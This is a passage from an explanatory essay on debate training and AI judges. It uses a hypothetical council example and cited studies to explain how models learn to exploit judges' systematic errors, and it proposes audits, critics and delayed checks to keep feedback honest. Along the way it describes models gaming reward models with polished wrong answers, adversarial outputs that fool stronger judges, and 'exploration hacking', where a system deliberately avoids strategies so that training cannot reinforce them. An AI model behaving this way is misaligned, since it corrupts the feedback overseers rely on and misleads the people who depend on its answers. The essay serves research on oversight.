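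The two set-ups differ in several ways. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve before training, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or word fragments. Kenton and colleagues think the limit was meant to weaken the model artificially. Their own model had more to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. They also used more capable models and updated all of the model's connection strengths. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear why one judge held up and the other didn't.

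It is also unclear whether developers need to train the critic. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that using a fixed critic worked no better than using none. But they also cite experiments in which researchers picked the best of many attempts instead of training a model. In those experiments, a critic improved accuracy, and optimising the critic as well added little.

### What carries over to human juries

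The basic mechanism also applies to human judges, because it requires only a judge who makes systematic errors, and people make many. Human judges probably also prefer longer answers, since AI persuaders lost much of their advantage over people when researchers limited the length and speed of their replies.

Kenton and colleagues also tried showing the judge two solutions and asking which was better, hoping that a correct solution would expose a wrong one. The model learned to exploit this judge even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. This should worry anyone who collects human ratings, since RLHF usually asks people for this kind of comparison.

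Human feedback is closer to this experiment than it looks, because the reward model that stands in for residents between rounds of ratings is also a frozen AI judge. The language model can exploit the reward model's errors even if no resident would make them. When residents rate the new leaflets, they may notice that something has gone wrong.

Some of the tricks probably wouldn't work on people. The phrase "the judge is convinced" in the middle of an argument is unlikely to persuade a councillor. People can also become suspicious, compare notes and stop falling for a trick they have seen ten times. But they get tired, and a tired resident may start judging corrections by their links and tone. People can also come to like a style because they see it often. A frozen judge doesn't change in these ways, so the experiment can't show whether a human jury would get better or worse over thirty rounds.

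The mathematics problems also had answers that the researchers could check. The team's blog post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, presents debate as promising for "fuzzy tasks", where answers are hard to verify, but that remains a hope. Bob can point to a missing step in a proof, but if he argues that a leaflet about parking is unfair, a judge may have no independent way to tell whether his objection is good or only clever.

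### The safety case for debate

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what developers would have to show before they could rely on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Here the use is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, where it could do harm by faking results. The argument has four claims:

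1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game well. Neither debater could do much better with a different strategy, a condition called an approximate equilibrium.
2. At that equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in only a small share of cases.
3. The share stays small in use, because debate and training continue.
4. The setting can tolerate the errors that remain.

For the third claim, developers would keep debating the system's answers and actions while people used it, and retrain it at regular intervals. The setting is low-stakes when ρ × k is small compared with everything at stake, where ρ is the most harm one decision can do and k is the number of decisions between updates. If a wrong delivery permit ruling costs a shop at most £2,000 and developers retrain the system after every 20 rulings, ρ × k is £40,000. With a perfect training signal, the total loss over T decisions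 grows no faster than ρ × k × √T. A hundred times as many decisions would raise that limit only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision would fall.

The phrase "perfect training signal" matters because Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out during training, but not their systematic ones. If the second claim is false because judges share a blind spot, further training will keep rewarding the errors they miss, as it did with the polished errors on Mill Street.

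Current evidence bears mostly on the first two claims. Kenton and colleagues played Alice and Bob against earlier and later versions of each other. Bob seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training and Alice at about 40%, with no obvious cycling between strategies. This is consistent with an equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out a better strategy that neither had tried. Buhl and colleagues worry that a capable system might deliberately avoid a winning strategy so that training can't reinforce it. They call this exploration hacking and know of no reliable way to rule it out.

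On the second claim, the results are encouraging but far from sufficient. The critic kept the judge useful for longer, but about a quarter of Alice's answers were still wrong at her peak. In a separate test with true answers as the reward, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of his assessments. *When Debate Fails*, by Guan and Hou, tests the prover-estimator protocol, on which Buhl and colleagues base their sketch, by training language-model agents on long reasoning tasks with checkable answers. Its subtitle describes the problem as "incentive misalignment", which the second claim has to rule out.

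The experiments provide much less evidence about the other two claims. Alice stayed accurate through further training, but on the same kind of mathematics, whereas people will ask a system in use about subjects that are new to it. The fourth claim depends on the setting rather than the training. It is plausible for a correction that raters can vote down, but less so for a ruling that could close a shop. Buhl and colleagues also exclude questions of value, so even a complete safety case would not cover whether quiet matters more than parking. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong argument of this kind.

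### What could keep feedback honest?

Replacing the jurors is the simplest remedy. New residents won't be tired or used to the system's style, but they may fall for the same tricks. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained models with AI judges, then tested them with a stronger AI judge treated as the gold standard. Models trained with judges able to reason at length scored well by writing adversarial outputs, texts that exploit a judge's weaknesses. These outputs also did well on Arena-Hard, a widely used test with its own AI judge. El and Zou's human check also suggests that new judges can be fooled, since the people in it had taken no part in the training.

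The new jurors therefore need to make different errors from the old ones. In the Mill Street example, replacing half the residents with other ordinary residents would change nothing. But suppose the replacements are traffic engineers, who accept only 40% of polished errors and the same 80% of sound corrections as the residents. The jury's average acceptance of polished errors then falls from 95% to 67.5%. This is below the 80% for sound corrections, so training now removes the polished errors.

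A critic can have the same effect without new jurors if it finds errors that the current jurors miss and they check what it says. The council should limit the critic's length and let the other side reply, at least when jurors struggle to check objections themselves. It should also record how often jurors reject sound corrections, because that rate will rise first if the critic is winning with bad objections. Rewarding the critic only for leading the jury to the truth requires knowing the true answers, and Bob learned slowly under that rule.

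Delayed checks against facts avoid relying on the jury's impressions. If an AI system predicts that shops will lose 10% of their trade after the closure, the council can compare the prediction with the takings a year later and base part of the reward on the result. The system can't change the takings by arguing well, though a recession could change them. The check also comes too late for most training. If developers update the system every month, they will have updated it twelve times before the first result arrives. Delayed checks work only for claims that events can confirm or refute.

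Audits are faster. The council could set aside cases that developers never use for training, have experts establish the right answers, and compare them with the system's answers and the jury's verdicts. In the example, checking 50 approved corrections would reveal about two polished errors after round 5, four after round 10 and seventeen after round 20, so even this small audit would show the trend while approval was still rising.

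Testing a system on new cases isn't enough to show that it has become more truthful if the same jury judges them. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, judge hacking began sooner, and it carried over to unseen problems more easily than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. An audit therefore needs answers known to be correct, and a stronger AI judge is a risky substitute for them.

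Developers also have to act on the results without training on them. If they keep releasing whichever version scores best on the same cases, the system will gradually be fitted to the audit, so the council should keep the cases secret and replace them regularly. OpenAI's expert testers noticed something wrong before the GPT-4o update went out, but the company overruled them. It has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trials with users look good.

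Experts can't supply a right answer to questions of value. The council could instead give a few randomly chosen residents a full day to consider some of the leaflets that the jury approved in a minute. If they regularly change their minds about the newer leaflets but not the older ones, the system has probably learned to win quick approval that people withdraw once they have time to think.
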